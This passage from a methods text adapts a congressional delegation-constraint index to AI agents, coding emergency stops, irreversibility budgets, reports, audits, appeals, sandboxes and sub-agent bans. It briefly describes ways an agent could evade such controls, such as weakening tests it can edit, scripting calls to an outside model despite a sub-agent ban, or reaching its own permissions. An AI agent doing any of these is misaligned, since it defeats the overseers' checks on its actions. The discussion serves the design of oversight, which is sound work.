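An emergency stop prevents an agent's future actions but doesn't undo its past ones. Suppose the purchasing agent places 200 orders evenly over an eight-hour day, and a manager stops it after two hours. The stop prevents 150 orders, but the firm still has to deal with the 50 already placed. The *Five-Plane* architecture therefore treats pausing and rolling back as separate operations.

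An emergency stop is therefore not a veto, and it matches none of the other thirteen categories. The nearest statutory equivalent is Congress's power to repeal a law. The coder should record the stop as a separate item and note who can use it, whether it works without the agent's cooperation, and whether it also halts sub-agents. The stop can help to supply a veto in one case, when actions wait in a queue and the stop cancels them by emptying it.

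Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also do damage. An agent stopped after paying an invoice but before recording the payment leaves the accounts wrong, and a drone can't just shut off in mid-air. A good stop procedure therefore specifies the state the agent should end up in.

### An irreversibility budget

A veto deals with one action at a time, but an agent can also do harm through many small steps that are hard to reverse together. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for military agents to limit this. Each action receives a score from 0, for a fully reversible action such as reading a database, to 1, for a fully irreversible one such as transmitting permission to release a weapon. Software adds up the scores:

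I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

Here ι(a) is the score of action a, and I(t) is the total after t actions. When the total reaches the budget the commander set, the agent must pause until a human renews its authorization.

Sahoo illustrates the idea with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5.0 and share a collective budget of 25.0. A drone whose actions each score 0.1 would pause after the fiftieth. The collective budget prevents the group from doing together what no single drone could do alone. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the collective limit applies first if the drones use more than 25/8, or about 3.1, on average.

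The published rule compares the total with the budget after each action, so a drone at 4.9 could take an action that scores 1.0 and reach 5.9 before it paused. Software could prevent this by checking the new total before the action, as it could with a cap on purchases. Sahoo also requires agents to present their planned actions with the projected total, so a commander could intervene earlier.

Adding up scores can also hide a serious action among minor ones. Suppose two purchasing agents each have a budget of 5.0. Emailing a supplier scores 0.1, and permanently deleting the firm's accounts scores 1.0.

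| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 50 | 20 |
| Permanent deletions of accounts | 0 | 1 |
| Total score | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Average score per action | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Must pause | Yes | No |

Agent A has to stop after sending fifty routine emails, while Agent B may continue after destroying the accounts because it has 2.0 of its budget left, and its average score looks harmless. A lower budget would stop Agent B but would also stop Agent A even sooner. A better remedy is a second rule requiring approval for any action that scores above, say, 0.8, however much of the budget remains.

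Irreversibility isn't the same as severity. A non-refundable $40 ticket may be as irreversible as the loss of the accounts. Sahoo's scoring helps by also considering how many parties an action affects and how urgently someone would need to reverse it, but no action can score more than 1. Sahoo acknowledges that the framework's measures still need calibration.

Other rules in the framework may restrict an agent long before it has spent its budget. The share of the budget remaining is one of six measures of human control, and the lowest of the six is the overall score. When that score falls below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. A single drone with a budget of 5.0 reaches this point once it has used more than 2.0, so a coder who read only the budget would overstate the drone's freedom.

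The account of the invented mission also leaves out a step. The remaining share is 0.71 at minute 33, but the overall score of 0.86 at minute 45 is possible only if that share has risen to at least 0.86. A running total can't fall, so the commander must have replenished the budget.

An irreversibility budget fits none of the fourteen categories. It isn't a veto, because it cancels nothing. It also isn't an approval gate under the rule used here, because each renewal covers later actions the approver hasn't seen. A cap on deletions is a budget of this kind, in which each deletion scores 1 and everything else scores 0. The coder should record either one separately, along with its size and who assigns the scores. If the agent scores its own actions, the limit is instructed.

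A mode that allows only reversible actions affects the index because it removes action types from the delegated share. If three of the purchasing agent's 12 delegated types are irreversible, r falls from 12/20 (0.60) to 9/20 (0.45) while the mode is active.

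## Coding reports, audits, hearings, appeals and compensation

Five of the fourteen categories rarely stop a decision by themselves, so an AI agent can be subject to all five and still take every action it chooses. Reporting and direct oversight give Congress information, public hearings and appeals let affected people object, and compensations reduce the losses of people harmed by a decision.

The index gives reports, audits, hearings, appeals and compensation each the same weight as an approval gate. For an agent with a delegation ratio of r = 0.60 and no other constraints, the five together would lower discretion from 0.60 to 0.60 × 9/14 = 0.39. The coder therefore needs a test for each category that excludes controls that exist only in name.

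### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for Congress to learn what agencies do. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) list reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings as examples. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch agencies for it. Fire alarm oversight takes fewer of Congress's resources because the people affected do much of the watching. A Congress that seldom inspects an agency may therefore still control it fairly well.

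Direct oversight and reading an agency's regular reports both count as police patrols, and an appeals procedure counts as a fire alarm. Public hearings also let outsiders raise an alarm, but before the decision takes effect. The hearings in the lecture notes are different because Congress uses them to question an agency.

Audits and complaints find different mistakes. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 6,000 decisions in a month and six are wrong. An auditor checks 100 decisions at random, and any supplier harmed by a mistake has a 30 percent chance of complaining. The table gives the chance that at least one of the six mistakes is found.

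| Method | Six suppliers wrongly dropped | Six suppliers overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of 100 decisions | 10% | 10% |
| Complaints | 88% | 0% |

Complaints reveal many more mistakes when the mistakes harm outsiders, but an overpaid supplier has no reason to complain. An auditor would have to check nearly 40 percent of the decisions to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. But software can compare every payment with its invoice, so it may be cheaper to patrol an AI agent than a federal agency.

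The 30 percent figure depends on how easy it is to complain. If complaining takes an hour, only people with large losses will bother, but if it takes one click, the firm may receive so many baseless complaints that it overlooks the serious ones.

### Reporting requirements

Under the original rule, coders look for a specific duty to report on an agency's rulemaking. Congress attaches similar duties to other decisions. For example, a defense act for fiscal year 2019, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), lets the secretary of the navy waive a limit on a ship's overseas deployment, but the secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of the waiver, when it is expected to end and the reasons for it.

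According to the Congressional Research Service, most reporting provisions specify the report's content, who submits it, who receives it, when it is due, and whether it is a single report or a recurring one. These elements make a good test of whether an agent is subject to a reporting requirement. The coder should mark reporting as present if a person or program must send specified information about the agent's delegated actions to a named person or position, on a schedule or after a specified event.

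A stored log fails this test because it isn't sent to anyone. An investigator may find it very useful, but the principal can remain unaware of its contents.

| Arrangement for the purchasing agent | Reporting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software records every order in a searchable log | Absent | Nobody receives the log |
| A web page shows current spending | Absent | Nobody has to look at it |
| Software emails the finance director a list of orders every Monday | Present | It has a recipient and a schedule |
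| Software alerts the duty manager to any order from a new supplier | Present | It has a recipient and a triggering event |
| The agent's instructions require a weekly summary for the manager | Present, instructed | It depends on the agent's compliance |

An agent may also have to report before it can act, as in the navy's waiver. If software won't place an order until it has sent the notice, the agent can't skip the report. When the notice must arrive early enough for the recipient to respond, the control belongs in the consultation category.

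The coder should find out who chooses the report's contents. In a 2020 investigation, Operation Fouled Anchor, the US Coast Guard examined more than 100 allegations of sexual assault at its academy. According to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026), it later acknowledged that its annual reports to Congress had not been open about the findings. A congressional investigation found evidence of intentional withholding. An agent that writes its own summary may omit a mistake simply because it didn't recognize it. Separate software that compiles the report from a log of the agent's tool calls avoids both problems, as long as the agent can't alter the log.

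### Late and unread reports

Congress often doesn't receive the reports it demands. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, compared the Coast Guard's report on sexual assault and harassment in fiscal year 2022 with the law that requires it. The report fully included five of the 11 required elements, partially included four and omitted two. It was also about a year late. By December 2025, the Coast Guard had not issued the next two reports, which were due in January 2024 and January 2025.

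Part of the cause was that the Coast Guard had used outdated statutory language and faulty templates for several years. Its officials told GAO that compiling the report was straightforward because they mostly updated the previous one. An agent's weekly report could easily become outdated in the same way if its owner adds new tools without changing the template.

There are signs that the problem extends beyond the Coast Guard. An earlier GAO review found that the Defense Department's legislative affairs office often took several months just to identify and assign reporting requirements. Schuman (2024), an advocate for a more efficient Congress, told a House subcommittee that before a recent reform Congress could not systematically identify all its overdue reports.

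Delivering a report doesn't ensure that anybody reads it. In 2014 Congress was expecting 4,291 reports, according to the Washington Post's *Unrequired Reading* (2014). At least 15 employees in six offices worked each year on one about the ban on importing dog and cat fur, and none of the seven committees that received it described it as useful. An Agriculture Department employee stopped sending another report in the 1990s and never heard from anyone about it. Other reports, including those on Medicare's finances, had plenty of readers, but staff had trouble finding them among the rest.

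Access has improved since then. By May 2026, the Government Publishing Office had put more than 1,000 mandated reports from 90 agencies online, twice as many as in October 2024 (GPO 2026). That is still few compared with the more than 3,000 reporting requirements that the Congressional Research Service found in the laws of a single two-year Congress. Publication also lets outsiders read the reports, which adds an element of fire-alarm oversight to police-patrol oversight.

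An unread report can still limit an official, much as an unused veto can. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a duty to notify Congress may discourage the executive from actions that could provoke legislation. An AI agent may have no information about the report, so the report limits the agent's freedom mainly if somebody reads it and then changes a permission or reverses an action. Giving reporting the same weight as the other categories is therefore harder to justify for agents than for agencies.

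The coder should mark reporting as present if any required report reached its recipient during the period under study, even if it went unread, and absent if none did. The control includes delivering the report, but whether it is read depends on the recipient, just as attention at an approval gate depends on the approver. The coding sheet should also give the date of the last report that led the principal to ask a question or make a change. If no report ever has, readers can recalculate the score without the reporting category.

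A firm can test whether anyone reads its reports by planting a harmless discrepancy and seeing whether anyone asks about it. An official at Customs and Border Protection proposed a cruder test for the fur report: leave it unsent for a year and see whether anyone asked. The official's superiors refused.

### Direct oversight

In the original index, direct oversight means a procedure by which an outside body reviews the agency's activities. For example, the Federal Banking Agency Audit Act of 1978 let the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) audit the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators. The act excluded deliberations on monetary policy from the audit, so the auditors could not examine the Federal Reserve's most important decisions.

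For an agent, the reviewer must be outside the team that runs it. The coder should mark direct oversight as present if such a reviewer has a standing duty to examine the agent's actions and can get the records without relying on the team to select them. An internal audit department counts as outside the team if its head doesn't answer to the manager responsible for the agent. The engineers who built the agent don't count, however thorough their weekly reviews are. If one person sets up and uses an agent alone, direct oversight is absent unless that person hires someone else to review it.

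An audit of a vendor's security isn't enough, because it doesn't examine what the agent did for this principal. The coder should also ask whether the auditor may see the agent's most consequential actions, given the gap in the 1978 act. An auditor who can read the purchase orders but not the supplier negotiations may miss the reason for a bad contract.

The reviewer can use a language model to read the records. The coding depends on who controls the model and who receives its findings. A model that blocks actions before they happen belongs under required approval, even if the audit department runs it.

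Only 7 percent of Epstein and O'Halloran's laws contain this category, a figure that greatly understates how often Congress examines agencies. The Coast Guard audit took place because members of Congress asked for it. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, suggests that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight significantly affects agencies' behavior. The index leaves out much of this effect because Congress can start an inquiry without having written one into the law.

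An agent's principal can usually open the logs at any time, but the coder shouldn't count this power. It resembles Congress's general power to investigate, and counting it would make the category present in nearly every deployment. The coder should look for a review that somebody is required to carry out.

Slow audits are a larger problem for agents than for agencies because agents act faster. GAO's audit of the Coast Guard reports took 18 months, from July 2024 to January 2026. In that time, a purchasing agent that placed 200 orders a day would place about 108,000. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring will work for agents that act at such speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret. Reid and colleagues warn that human overseers can be overwhelmed before anyone manages to intervene. An annual audit could still find a recurring fault, but the coder should record how long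 a fault could continue before the next review.

The firm's auditor may also see only the firm's side of each exchange if the purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers' agents. Reid and colleagues point out that an organization loses its unilateral reach over the whole system once several organizations deploy agents in a shared environment. The coder should still mark direct oversight as present, because the category concerns the firm's own agent, but should note what the auditor can't inspect.

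### Public hearings

The original coding rule requires an explicit duty to hold hearings. Under the Endangered Species Act, the government must hold a public hearing on a proposal to list a species if anyone requests one within 45 days of the published notice. People who object can speak before the decision is final.

Few constraints on AI agents fall in the hearings category, because most of what agents do is too minor or too private for a hearing. For example, a software agent that edits a file affects few people outside the firm, and suppliers don't expect a hearing before each paper order.

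The coder should mark a hearing as present only if the people affected by a proposed action are notified of it and given a stated time to respond, and their responses must be considered before the agent acts. Suppose a landlord's AI agent can change the rules for a shared courtyard. If software holds each change for 14 days while tenants comment, and the agent or a manager has to answer the comments, this counts as a hearing. A feedback form that tenants can use after the change doesn't count.

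A conversation with a customer usually isn't a hearing. A customer-service agent reads a refund request before deciding, but the customer is applying for something and hasn't seen a proposed decision. The agent does hold a hearing of a kind if it must tell a customer that it intends to close their account, give its reason and wait a week for an answer. The coder can accept a written exchange because the chance to influence the decision matters more than meeting in person.

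Anyone the action affects may speak at a hearing, whereas consultation involves only the parties that the rule selects, such as the legal department.

The denominator stays at fourteen, so the highest possible f for agents without hearings is 13/14, and an agent with r = 0.60 can't score below 0.60/14, or about 0.04. This distortion is small and affects agents with the same r equally.

### Appeals procedures

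In the original index, an appeals procedure lets a party harmed by a decision contest it. Under the Social Security Act, for example, someone whose claim the agency denies has 60 days to request a hearing and, after the agency's final decision, another 60 days to sue in federal court. The court can affirm, change or reverse the decision, or send it back to the agency.

The act settles who may appeal, by when, and what the appeal can achieve. An agent's appeals procedure should do the same. The coder should mark the category as present if:

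- a person harmed by the agent's action has standing, meaning the right to bring an appeal
- the person learns of the action and has a stated period in which to contest it
- a human has to reconsider it
- that human can change the outcome or order a remedy

Requiring a human to reconsider a decision is stricter than the original rule, which doesn't specify who does so. A second language model might correct many mistakes quickly, but it may share the first model's blind spots, as may automated reviewers of agents' proposed actions. The coder can record an automated appeal as a separate item.

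A complaints address doesn't count as an appeal if nobody has to reconsider anything, and neither does a button that makes the same agent try again. The manager's right to cancel an order isn't an appeal either, because the manager acts for the principal and the supplier has no say in whether the manager uses that right.

Appeals reveal wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, because people don't appeal decisions in their favor. Suppose a customer-service agent wrongly refuses 20 refunds and wrongly grants 20. If half of the wrongly refused customers appeal, the firm learns of ten mistakes, all of them refusals. A firm that adjusted the agent using only appeals would gradually make it too generous, so it would need an audit to find the wrongly granted refunds.

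To appeal, a person also has to know whom to appeal to. In what Reid and colleagues call open environments, persistent agents work through public infrastructure with no central governing authority. Someone harmed by an agent there may not be able to find out whose agent it was.

People appear to care whether they can contest an automated decision. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed people in the United Kingdom descriptions of either humans or AI handling tax administration, welfare benefits and bail assessments. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Descriptions that stressed how hard the AI's role was to understand, reverse or contest sharply lowered both. The experiment measured reactions to descriptions, so it can't establish whether an appeals procedure would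 correct many decisions.

### Legal rights to contest automated decisions

Some deployments have an appeals procedure because the law requires one. These procedures belong in the full count, with a note that the law imposed them. But several provisions that sound like rights of appeal don't grant one.

| Provision | What it offers an affected person | Appeals procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Human intervention and a chance to contest many decisions made solely by automated means | Present for decisions within its scope |
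| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | No individual right; high-risk systems must allow effective human oversight | Absent |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | An explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions | Absent |
| Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024 | An appeal against an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible | Present only if the review is available and the provision is in force |
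| California's 2025 rules on automated decisions | A right to opt out, which a business can often replace with an appeal to a human | Present only if the business offers the appeal |

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A refused loan would normally qualify, but a refused $40 refund probably wouldn't. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it doesn't help a supplier that the purchasing agent drops.

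Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so it may cease to apply if a bank adds an official who properly reviews each of its loan agent's refusals. The deployment gains a required approval and may lose its appeals procedure, which would leave f unchanged. Whether applicants are better off depends on how carefully the official reviews the refusals.

An explanation under Article 86 can help someone decide whether to appeal and on what grounds, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. Article 14 may lead a firm to add an approval gate or an emergency stop, which the coder would record separately.

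Coders need to check the dates each time, because legislators are changing several of these laws. Under the AI Act's original timetable, most of its rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of an amended act in late June. Coders should take the dates from the amended act, not from commentary on the 2024 text.

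Changes to the GDPR are at an earlier stage. The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White describes this as preparation for negotiations with the other EU institutions in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until a new text takes effect.

In the United States, Colorado's legislature postponed its AI act before the original start date, so the act's 2024 text is also an unreliable guide. California's rules, as adopted, require businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions to comply by 1 January 2027. A deployment that spans such a date may need to be coded separately for the periods before and after it.

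### Compensations

The original compensation category covers concessions, such as extra time to adjust, for a group that bears a policy's costs. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 offered payments and retraining to workers who lost their jobs because of tariff cuts. Congress had already decided that those workers deserved help, so the officials administering the cuts did not have to.

For an AI agent, the counterpart to statutory compensation is a concession that the principal, the law or a contract fixes in advance for people harmed by the agent's actions. The coder marks compensation as present if the agent can't withhold or reduce the concession. Many arrangements that people would ordinarily call compensation don't meet this test.

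| Arrangement | Compensation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers automatically receive $10 when the agent cancels a booking | Present | The concession is fixed in advance |
| A supplier receives 60 days' notice before the agent stops buying from it | Present | The supplier has time to adjust |
| The agent may offer unhappy customers up to $20 | Absent | The agent decides who receives the money |
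| The vendor will repay the firm's losses up to a year's fees | Absent | It divides a loss between the firm and the vendor |
| Insurance reimburses the firm for the agent's mistakes | Absent | The payment goes to the principal |
| Insurance pays harmed customers a fixed amount | Present | The people harmed receive a settled sum |

The third arrangement lets the agent make an additional decision. Offering money is an action type, so it belongs in the delegation ratio, and the $20 maximum is a spending limit. A coder who saw only the word "refund" might record a constraint, even though the firm had mostly given the agent more authority.

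Liability terms mainly decide who pays after something goes wrong. Kolt treats liability as one of three principles for governing agents, alongside inclusivity and visibility, and questions whether conventional incentives will work on the agents themselves. Liability can still influence the people who build and run agents, since a firm that expects to pay for mistakes may lower a budget cap or add an approval gate. The coder already counts those limits, so counting the liability clause too would record its effect twice.

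Insurance can make a firm less careful. Suppose a control costs $500 a month and prevents $2,000 a month in losses. An uninsured firm gains $1,500 a month by using it. If insurance covers 80 percent of the losses, the control saves the firm only $400 a month, which is less than it costs. The firm will probably drop the control unless the insurer requires it or charges a higher premium without it.

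If the insurance pays harmed customers a fixed amount, the deployment gains a compensation category. If the firm then drops a control that was the only one in its category, f and the discretion score are the same as before the insurance, even though the agent can now cause losses that the control used to prevent.

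## Coding rules, exemptions, limits on which agent may act, and controls with no statutory category

The three remaining categories are rulemaking requirements, exemptions and limits on appointments. They are easy to confuse with a smaller grant of authority because they limit how an agent acts, on whom, or through whom. Some controls that Congress never needed, such as running an agent's code in an isolated environment, are easy to confuse in the same way.

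A short policy file printed by Podala Narasimha contains three rules that need three different codings. A Kubernetes server applies them to agents' requests to create, change or delete certain running programs:

- Agents may not modify programs in the areas that run the system itself or house the agents. This is an exemption.
- Agents may not delete programs. This removes an action type from the delegated share.
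- Agents may not reduce a program to zero running copies. This is a rulemaking requirement, because the agent may still choose any other number.

A coder who entered all three as constraints would misclassify one. The file's error messages are also broader than its rules. According to one, agents may not delete "workloads", but the policy checks only two types of Kubernetes workload, so the coder should read the rule itself.

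### Specific standards and general exhortations

The Agricultural Act of 1949 told the secretary of agriculture to support the price of milk at between 75 and 90 percent of parity, a benchmark based on farmers' past purchasing power. The secretary was to choose whatever level within that band would assure an adequate supply. The band is a rulemaking requirement, since the courts could easily tell whether a price fell inside it. The "adequate supply" standard restricts the secretary much less, because a secretary could argue that many different prices would meet it.

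For an AI agent, a rulemaking requirement is a required step, a criterion or a permitted range for an individual decision. Under the proposed coding rule, a statement counts as a rulemaking requirement only if someone who didn't write it can tell from the records whether the agent complied, and if it rules out at least one choice the agent could otherwise have made.

| Statement | Coding | Reason |
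|---|---|---|
| Merge code only if the project's tests pass | Rulemaking requirement | The test results show whether the agent complied |
| Get three quotes before any order over $500 | Rulemaking requirement | The quotes are on file |
| Keep between 10 and 30 days' supply of paper | Rulemaking requirement | The band leaves a choice but limits it |
| Choose the supplier that offers the best value | None | The agent could defend almost any choice |
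| Handle customer data carefully | None | Two readers could disagree about any case |
| When stock falls to 10 boxes, order 20 from supplier A | Not delegated | The statement settles the whole decision |

The last row shows that a standard can become too specific to count as a constraint. If the 1949 act had fixed milk at 80 percent of parity, the secretary would have had nothing to decide. Likewise, an instruction that leaves the agent no choice belongs in the delegation ratio, and the coder shouldn't also enter it under rulemaking.

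Coders of European Union laws draw a similar line. For *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues wrote a program that finds constraints from the grammar of each sentence. It found more constraints than the human coder did, especially on member states. The researchers suspect that when a sentence said member states "shall" do something, the human coder often counted it as a constraint only if detailed rules followed. They doubt that general grammatical rules can make this distinction, because what counts as detailed depends on the policy.

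A search for words like "must" and "never" would probably overcount an agent's constraints for the same reason. It could also count a grant of authority as a limit. Under the EU program's rules, "the Commission shall inform" indicates a constraint, but "shall" followed by an ordinary verb such as "apply" indicates a power. An agent's instructions might contain both "you must inform the manager of each refund", which limits the agent, and "you must decide each refund request", which gives it authority.

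The proposed rule is looser than the standard Zheng and colleagues used for automatic enforcement. "Run the full test suite before committing" failed their standard, but it counts here because a person can look up which tests the project has. The coder marks it as instructed unless software blocks untested code. Even then, the coder marks it as instructed if the agent can edit the tests, because the agent could pass by weakening them.

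Three further limits keep this category from absorbing the others:

- A statement that fits another category goes there. A duty to consult the legal department is a required step, but it belongs under consultation, and a maximum refund belongs under spending limits.
- A limit on how many decisions the agent makes stays out, since it doesn't affect how the agent makes any one of them. A cap on deletions therefore remains a separate item on the coding sheet.
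- The category counts once, however many standards there are. EU directives of 1977 and 1980 on nurses and midwives contain several detailed rules on years of schooling and hours of training, but Franchino and colleagues point out that all of them fall into one category out of twelve.

Some standards concern combinations of actions. Podala Narasimha describes Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which is based on the observation that serious harm usually requires three things in the same session: exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data or powers, and a way to communicate externally or change something. Suppose a firm forbids its agent to send messages outside in any session where it has read both a stranger's email and confidential files. Each action remains delegated, so r doesn't change, but a reviewer can tell from the session's log whether the agent complied. The coder should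 mark a rulemaking requirement.

Most deployments with written instructions will probably contain at least one specific standard, as most laws do, so this category will do little to distinguish one agent from another. Whether software enforces the standard will often be more informative than whether the standard exists.

### Exemptions and the size of the task

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 initially exempted employers with fewer than 100 workers from its ban on job discrimination, and lowered that threshold to 25 over three years. An agent's exemptions are the customers, accounts or data it may not touch. A customer-service agent might decide all refunds except those for customers suing the firm.

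Exemptions may not constrain anyone. Epstein and O'Halloran found that exemptions were the only category clearly less common in laws that delegated more, with a correlation of −0.152. The relationship is weak, accounting for only about 2 percent of the variation. But if exemptions were mainly a safeguard against an agency with a lot of authority, the correlation should be positive.

One possible explanation is that Congress writes exemptions when it writes the details of a policy itself, as it does in tax law. Another is that an exemption mathematically lowers r if it counts as a major provision but delegates nothing. A law with 8 delegating provisions out of 20 has an r of 0.40, and adding two such exemptions would lower it to 8/22, or 0.36. Both explanations suggest that an exemption is at least partly a decision Congress kept for itself.

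The arithmetic doesn't apply to agents, because an exemption isn't an action type. A customer-service agent that may refund anyone and one that may refund anyone except litigants have the same list of action types and the same r. If the coder left exemptions out of f too, the two agents would get the same score. That is a good reason to keep the exemptions category, even though it describes the size of the task as much as the limits on it.

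The coder should mark an exemption only if the agent's job and tools would otherwise let it act on the excluded people or things. If the purchasing agent buys for the Chicago office, the Denver office isn't exempt, because its accounts were never part of the agent's job. If the agent buys for the whole firm except the research laboratory, the laboratory is exempt.

A list of permitted suppliers is harder to code fairly. Suppose a firm has ten suppliers. One agent may buy from any supplier except two named ones, and another may buy only from the other eight. Today they can buy from the same companies, but the second agent has less freedom because it can't use an eleventh supplier that appears next month. However, the first agent's restriction is coded as an exemption, which lowers its discretion score by 0.60/14, or 0.043, while the second agent's is coded as a narrower grant. The narrower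 grant lowers r only if the agreed list of action types includes "buy from a new supplier". Otherwise, the stricter list has no effect on the score, and the coder should say so in a note.

Some exemptions from an agent's authority protect the other limits on it. Podala Narasimha's design keeps passwords, access tokens and permission settings out of an agent's standard read-only role, because an agent that could reach them might gain further authority. An agent that cannot change its own permissions is less likely to bypass its approval gates.

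In a statute, an exemption usually frees outsiders from an agency's power. An exemption in a company policy might instead free the agent from a limit, as in "orders from the executive office are exempt from approval". The coder should treat this as a gap in the approval gate.

### Who may exercise the authority

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created a five-member commission and allowed no more than three members to belong to the same party. The president still chose the members, but from a smaller set of people. Limits of this kind restrict who can make the decisions Congress has delegated, without restricting the decisions themselves.

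Lists of approved models, certification requirements and bans on using sub-agents can do the same for AI agents. They count as appointment limits only if they restrict someone other than the principal. A finance director who picks a model for the purchasing agent is doing what Congress does when it names the agency that will run a program, which isn't an appointment limit. But a vendor may later replace the model without involving the director, or software may send each request to whichever model is cheapest at the time. A list of approved models restricts those choices.

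| Arrangement for the purchasing agent | Appointment limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The finance director chooses one model from several | Absent | The principal is making its own choice |
| The vendor may switch only to models on the firm's list | Present | The list restricts the vendor |
| Any replacement model must pass the firm's purchasing test | Present | The test restricts who may fill the role |
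| The vendor advertises a security certificate | Absent | The agent could keep its role without it |
| The agent may not start sub-agents | Present | The agent must make the decisions itself |
| The agent may use only sub-agents the firm has approved | Present | The list restricts the agent's choice |

An approved name may not identify what runs. Podala Narasimha warns that the operator of an approved tool server can change how it describes its tools at any time. The same design avoids this problem for sandboxes by identifying their software with a hash, so that only the exact version the firm chose can run. A list of models needs similar precision. If it approves "the latest version" of a model, the vendor decides which version that is, and the limit restricts only the choice of vendor.

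A list of approved tool servers is usually a restriction on tools, not an appointment limit, because a database or a payment service carries out the agent's decisions and doesn't make them. But a server that runs its own model and decides which supplier to use is a sub-agent, whatever the vendor calls it.

A ban on sub-agents may also be easy to get around, because an agent that can run arbitrary code might write a script that calls a language model and gives it part of the task. In Podala Narasimha's design, the sandbox that runs generated code typically has no internet connection, so such a script couldn't reach an outside model. If a design has no such barrier, the coder should mark the ban as "instructed".

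The coder should count a ban on handing work to a sub-agent only as an appointment limit. Handing off work is a way of carrying out other actions, so it should be left off the list of action types. Listing it there would count the ban twice, lowering r and raising f.

### Restricted tools, sandboxes, interruption and testing

Four common controls on AI agents match none of the fourteen categories. The coder can let a control lower r, give it a new category, or record it outside the index.

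| Control | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Restricted tools | Lower r if they remove an action type |
| Isolation in a sandbox | Lowers r for the action types it removes; otherwise stays out |
| A power to interrupt the agent | Stays out |
| A duty to supervise the agent live | Fifteenth category, in a supplementary score |
| Testing before release | Stays out |

**Restricted tools.** An agent can't take an action it has no tool for, so that action isn't delegated. Suppose the purchasing agent, with r = 12/20 and seven categories present, loses the tool it used to cancel contracts. Cancelling contracts is still part of the job, but the staff now do it, so r falls to 11/20.

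- Correct score: 0.55 × 7/14 = 0.275
- Score if the coder also marks a constraint: 0.55 × 6/14 = 0.236

The agent's discretion started at 0.30, and the missing tool should lower it by 0.025. Counting the tool twice lowers it by 0.064, more than two and a half times as much. The mistake is easy to make because the firm's documentation may list "no access to contract cancellation" among its safeguards, and a coder looking for constraints will want to count it as one. Removing the action type from the list understates the reduction instead. With r = 11/19, discretion would be 0.289, a drop less than half the correct size.

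Some additions to an agent do not change r. Reid and colleagues distinguish memory and planning modules, which help a model perform better, from software that expands the actions it can take. A planning module may make the purchasing agent much more effective, but the agent still has the same 12 decisions.

Many firms need constraints as well as restricted tools because access rights alone can't express some limits. Podala Narasimha notes that ordinary Kubernetes access rights can allow or forbid changing the number of copies of a program, but they can't allow every number except zero. That requires a second set of rules to check the content of each request. Access rights generally affect r, while a rule about the content of a permitted action is usually a rulemaking requirement or a spending limit.

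An agent's permissions can also depend on which user it acts for. In the same design, the agent gets only the permissions that both it and the user hold. If a clerk's permissions cover only seven of the purchasing agent's 12 delegated action types, then r is 7/20 when the agent works for the clerk and 12/20 when it works for a manager who holds all 12. The coder should score the widest set of permissions that any user can give the agent, and report the narrower set beside it.

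**Sandboxes.** A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's code can run without reaching the rest of the system. Podala Narasimha's version combines several controls, which the coder should code separately: a barrier between the code and the machine's operating system, the absence of credentials, caps on processing power and memory, and, typically, the lack of an internet connection.

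The missing connection may remove action types such as sending files outside the firm. The caps on processing power and memory limit the total computation available, so they don't count as spending limits under the strict rules. The barrier around the operating system stops code from breaking out of its environment. Nobody gave the agent authority to break out, so the barrier takes no authority away and isn't counted in the index, however important it is for security.

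A sandbox often enforces a limit that already existed. If the instructions forbid sending files outside the firm, the coder has left that action out of the delegated share. Disconnecting the sandbox from the network then changes the entry from instructed to enforced, but doesn't lower r again.

Like an emergency stop, a power to interrupt an agent is left out of the index because the agent's authority doesn't depend on whether the principal uses that power.

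Compulsory live supervision is the best candidate for a fifteenth category. Suppose the purchasing agent may run only while a named employee is watching and able to stop it, and software pauses it when that employee logs off. This isn't an approval gate, because orders go out without anyone's consent, and it isn't direct oversight if the employee belongs to the team that runs the agent. None of the fourteen existing categories would then cover the rule, so it wouldn't change r. Congress had little use for such a rule because agencies take months to decide most things.

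Testing before release helps a principal decide how much to delegate, but it doesn't limit what the agent may decide afterwards. If a test leads the firm to withdraw a tool or add an approval gate, the coder already counts that change.

Two kinds of test affect the score. A test that every replacement model must pass before taking over is an appointment limit. If the agent's code must pass tests before it is merged, that is a rulemaking requirement, because the tests check the agent's work rather than the agent.

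### Changing the list and its denominator

Changing the fourteen categories has a precedent. *Delegating Powers in the European Community* (Franchino 2004) applied Epstein and O'Halloran's theory to 158 major European laws, using a list of twelve constraints. *Where does implementation lie?* (Migliorati 2021) also used twelve categories to study more recent EU laws.

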